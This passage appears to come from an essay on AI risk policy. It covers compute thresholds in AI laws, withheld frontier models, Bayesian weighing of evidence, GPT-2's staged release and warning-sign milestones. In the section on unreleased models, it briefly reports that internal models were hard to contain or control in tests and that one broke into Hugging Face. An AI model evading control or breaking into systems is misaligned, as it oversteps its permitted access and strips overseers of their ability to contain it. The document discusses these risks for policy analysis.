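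California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose "foundation model" whose training, including later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used training cost as well as computation, but lawmakers amended it to follow California's definitions closely.

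Crossing these lines doesn't make a model illegal. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce the risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that breaking one's own framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The state thus partly enforces lines that companies drew themselves, which gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague, since vague promises are harder to break. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic both address their legal obligations in separate documents.

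None of the three laws would cover MuZero, however much compute its training used, because it isn't general-purpose. That is reasonable for a game-playing model, but the same exclusion could apply to a specialised biological tool that RAND rated Red. GPT-3 was general-purpose, but its training took only about 3 × 10^23 operations, well below both compute thresholds.

### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

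Kaplan's December statement casts doubt on lines based on training compute. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains in ability than compute had.

If his count includes everything California's does, most of that year's Claude models weren't frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still fall under the law if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the line. But the law wouldn't require it to publish a report before releasing a model below the line. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, so the public hasn't lost much so far. A more secretive company with equally efficient methods could release an equally capable model and publish far less.

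The EU's lower threshold probably works better, because it covers any general-purpose model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and the Commission has other criteria for models below it. However, Kaplan didn't give exact figures, so we can't tell from his statement how many Claude models are in that range.

Any fixed compute line also becomes a worse measure of ability over time. Suppose developers need a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. It would then fall below California's line while being just as capable. Lowering the line would catch it, along with many harmless models. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs, which matters a great deal for reasoning models.

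The big advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there are no dangerous abilities to test for. It is a reasonable way to choose which models regulators should examine first, but Kaplan's figures are a good reason not to treat low compute as evidence that a model is safe.

### Mythos Preview and the models nobody has released

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

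The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this restriction, since it has no threshold for hacking. The decision shows that a company may hold back a valuable product even when no written rule requires it to, and that the policy's thresholds had missed what was then the most pressing danger. The restriction gave defenders some time, but perhaps not much. Five months later OpenAI released Astra, with its own limits on hacking.

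By November the argument had moved on to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

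OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said its responsibility starts in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are or examine the tests behind them. But neither reply, as Mills reports it, disputes that the internal models are hard to control.

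Anthropic is right that withholding a model solves only part of the problem. It prevents misuse by customers and makes misuse by others much harder unless somebody steals the weights. It does far less to prevent loss of control, because the company's staff still give the model tools, access and work. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had never been released. Internal use is also how a model can speed up AI research the most.

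A company that keeps its best models to itself may gain a large advantage over everyone else, including governments. If the gap between internal and public models grows, tests of the public ones will become a poorer guide to the most dangerous systems.

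## How should the evidence be weighed?

Outsiders can't test the unreleased models that worry those employees, so they have to judge from scores, incidents, theorems and the opinions of people who have seen more. An observation is evidence that a model family leads to catastrophe only if it is more likely when the family does than when it doesn't, so an impressive result that would have appeared either way shouldn't change anyone's mind.

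### From 10% to 11%, or to 53%

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a family leads to danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. All numbers in this example are invented. To account for an observation, they multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the observation if the family leads to danger, divided by the chance of seeing it if the family doesn't.

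| Observation | Chance if the family leads to danger | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record in one more game | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| Unaided success in a real-world field it wasn't trained for | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| No such success after a fair trial | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 5.5% |

A good game-playing method will probably win at another game whether or not it leads to something dangerous, so the record moves the odds only to 1.125 to 9. The real-world success moves them to 10 to 9. The third row follows from the second, because if a success would alarm someone, its absence should somewhat reassure them.

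The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. Someone who began at 1% would reach only about 9% after the real-world success, so two people can disagree about the danger even if they agree completely about the result.

How a system achieved a result can change the ratio. Yudkowsky (2017) says in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that people mostly learned from Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov that a machine could play excellent chess using methods that don't generalise easily. AlphaGo's methods were more general, so he took its success at Go as a sign that existing techniques would go further than he had expected.

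It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the family in the table then succeeds in a second, closely related field. A model that managed the first field would probably manage the second whether or not the belief is true. If the chance of the second success, *given the first*, is 0.9 when the belief is true and 0.8 when it is false, the belief rises only from 53% to 56%. Multiplying by 10 again would wrongly raise it to 92%. The 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October 2026 are likewise far from 372 independent pieces of evidence about its models.

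### Acting before the question is settled

A precaution is worthwhile when the chance of harm, multiplied by the loss the precaution would avert, exceeds the precaution's cost. Suppose that delaying a release to improve the model's safeguards costs $50 million and would avert a $10 billion loss if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.5%. A company that puts the chance at 2% should therefore delay, even though it thinks the model is probably harmless.

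In practice, a company needs a warning sign for deciding when to act, and must choose how sensitive to make it. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. The totals below include the cost of the precaution for every flagged model and a $10 billion loss for every dangerous model that isn't flagged.

| | Strict sign | Sensitive sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
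| Harmless models flagged | 10 of 990 | 200 of 990 |
| Total cost if each precaution costs $50 million | $51 billion | $20 billion |
| Total cost if each precaution costs $500 million | $58 billion | $115 billion |

The sensitive sign is much better when people respond with the less burdensome precaution, even though 96% of its alarms are false, but much worse when they respond with the more burdensome one. Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable therefore depends on what people do in response to an alarm.

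A serious objection to this rule is that it seems to let tiny chances of vast losses justify anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth amounts to eight expected deaths. If the loss also includes everyone who might ever live, almost any story about extinction would outweigh every ordinary concern.

One reply is that nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, and that the precaution itself might cause the catastrophe in some equally far-fetched way, such as by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. It is reasonable to ask for a threat pathway, and for some evidence that would raise or lower the estimate, before putting a number into the rule. This doesn't settle exactly how small a chance is too small to count, and any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

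But the objection is weak against the estimates people actually give for AI, such as Carlsmith's first estimate of about 5%. Someone who thinks that is far too high should dispute the estimate, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify spending a lot by the standards people apply to aircraft or dams.

### GPT-2 and the danger that came too early

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the trained model because it feared malicious uses, and released a much smaller version.

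Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic specialists in language processing had reacted largely negatively, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether to withhold the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched to a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over several months. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said that findings from its research partners or malicious use of the version it had just released might change the plan.

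OpenAI released the full model in November and reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found only some discussion of using it for things like spam. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release it.

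The lack of misuse is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI withheld the best version for those nine months, so little misuse was likely whether or not the fear was justified. Still, five years later, the predicted widespread harm from GPT-2 itself was hard to find. By then, training a similar model from scratch cost around $20, as Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later*.

In *Import AI 375* (2024), Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, looks back on the company's "very confident claims". He compares forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. OpenAI had found a plausible way for GPT-2 to do harm and treated that harm as imminent, without showing that a lack of fluent text was what held back propagandists or spammers. Its critics made a different mistake if they thought the whole family was nothing special,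 because GPT-3 used much the same design.

The staged release may still have been a good decision. It delayed one model by nine months, and a precaution that small can be worthwhile even if the harm never comes. But a false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next one. In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark says he now prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one future. He also warns that governments seldom give back powers they have gained, a drawback that an assessment of one release would miss.

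### The olympiad odds

Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate produced a cleaner test. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote down in advance how he would respond to an AI winning a gold medal. He would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. This commitment made it harder for him to dismiss the result afterwards.

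In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. According to a comment on Christiano's post, he later confirmed that the prediction had come true.

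The likelihood ratio also works for scoring forecasters. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand could now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1. Christiano thought even a twofold shift was probably too much, because neither man had considered the question very carefully. He also said the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been working on machine proofs.

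Christiano described his 8% as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He had looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and judged that the hardest problems would be very hard for machines. Some commenters thought he was too pessimistic, often because they expected specialised programs to solve the geometry problems and certain equations. OpenAI said its success hadn't come from a narrow method of that kind. This makes the medal better evidence of general ability than the bet required, for the same reason AlphaGo was more informative than Deep Blue.

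Yudkowsky lost a smaller dispute with Christiano in November 2021, the same month as the olympiad exchange. He first said EfficientZero flatly contradicted Christiano's view, but by the end of their discussion he conceded, "you win a Bayes point". He partly blamed the "winner's curse of exciting news", meaning that researchers tend to present their results in the most exciting way, so a dramatic first impression is usually too strong.

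They agreed that one event proves little and that people should judge forecasters on many forecasts together. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a big jump in any quarter, and another gives 20%. Each quiet quarter favours the first by a factor of about 1.2, while a jump favours the second by a factor of 4. It takes about eight quiet quarters to cancel one jump, so the more accurate forecaster, whichever it is, can appear to be wrong for quite a while.

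### Reading too much into a zero

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. When it appeared in March 2025, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini scored between 0% and about 1.5%, and a version of o3 scored about 4%. Some sceptics argued that there would be no AGI by 2030 because scores had barely risen since GPT-2. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a score above 50% for GPT-5.2.

The near-zero scores had been weak evidence from the start. The designers had looked for puzzles that AI models failed, so low scores on release were almost certain whether progress was about to speed up or stop. A test that hard also makes early improvement difficult to see and later improvement look like a breakthrough. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for its index, four equally spaced levels of ability could score 0.2%, 2%, 12% and 50%.

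The forecast about 2030 may still come true. The high score doesn't refute the sceptics' conclusion, because ARC-AGI-2's designers never said that solving the puzzles would make a program an AGI. It does remove one of the sceptics' arguments, that a method's current failures show what its successors can't do. Christiano's olympiad estimate had a similar weakness, since he was judging what would be difficult for later methods.

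Sceptics are sometimes right. People remember these cases of sceptics being wrong because the outcomes were striking, but other predictions erred in the opposite direction. Cyc's builders expected a steadily rising count of facts to produce general intelligence, and OpenAI expected harm from GPT-2 too soon.

### Why nobody will hear a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's essay argues that no indisputable sign will come before AGI itself. If so, waiting for one won't solve the problem that evidence is easy to misread.

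He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student looked at the others, who were also trying to seem calm.

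Yudkowsky points out that seeing smoke is better evidence of a fire than hearing an alarm, since most alarms are false. An alarm gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thinks AI will produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to say that the latest achievement was easier than it looked.

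Yudkowsky also doesn't think experts will know when AGI is near. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. But that supports his point, because if experts say the same thing whether or not a technology is near, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their saying it is hardly evidence.

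At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers who had agreed that AGI was far off to name the *least* impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, they tentatively gave two answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a paper reported scores of up to 70%, which was a big improvement but didn't prove the researcher wrong.

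He advises against waiting. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. The comparison treats the aliens' arrival as certain, but sceptics dispute that an AI catastrophe is coming. It works better as an argument for cheap precautions such as safety research, which can be worthwhile even if catastrophe is unlikely. It doesn't show that the same evidence justifies halting AI development.

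The disruption caused by false alarms also explains why an AI alarm would be harder to create than a fire alarm. Leaving a building takes a few minutes, so people tolerate fire alarms even though they are nearly always false. They wouldn't tolerate repeated false alarms that each stopped a billion-dollar training run.

### Milestones agreed in advance

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Perhaps a somewhat arbitrary sign would work for AI too if people agreed beforehand on the sign and how they would respond to it.

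In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to choose such signs, which they call canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Experts list the milestones on the way to a particular event, then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it makes easier. The canaries are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

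They illustrated the method with AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Interviews with 25 experts from several disciplines supplied a list of what machine learning still lacked, and Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves. It gave them three candidates:

- *Variable binding and disentangled representations* would let a system separate the parts of what it perceives and recombine them, which they thought grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on.
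- *Flexible memory* would let it store knowledge, reuse it and revise it as new information arrives.
- *Positing unobservables* would let it reason about things it can't see, such as what somebody intends.

Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor a few false warning signs than miss a real one. That low threshold makes sense for monitoring, which is inexpensive, but the earlier table shows why it could be a mistake for a halt. They also want the signs to prompt public debate, so that the people AI will affect can influence it while there is still time.

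Setting a milestone in advance answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, because it makes an achievement harder to dismiss once it has happened and can let people act without feeling foolish. A rule that binds the few companies able to train the most capable models could also work even if not everyone agreed with it.

But the three candidates are too vague to do this. Today's agents can keep notes and consult them later. One person would call this flexible memory, and another would call it a way of coping without flexible memory. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of dispute. A milestone needs a test, someone independent to judge the result, and an agreed response. People can still argue over even a precise threshold, as they did over Anthropic's factor of 2, and over an agreed response, as they did over OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models.

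Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that nobody can draw a reliable map, because people will understand the problem well enough to know which advances are missing only when few remain. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that their map is uncertain and will need revision, but reply that researchers already bet on private maps whenever they choose a project, and that a shared one is likely to be better. That is a good reason to make the map, though it does little to show that we are safe when none of its warning signs has appeared.

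The method also assumes some delay between the warning and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that one breakthrough could quickly unlock the rest, and they leave timescales to later work. OpenAI's jump from constant failure to constant success on the Zero Energy test showed that the delay can be very short. A useful milestone would therefore have to come well before the first success, and the response would have to be ready before any model reached that milestone.
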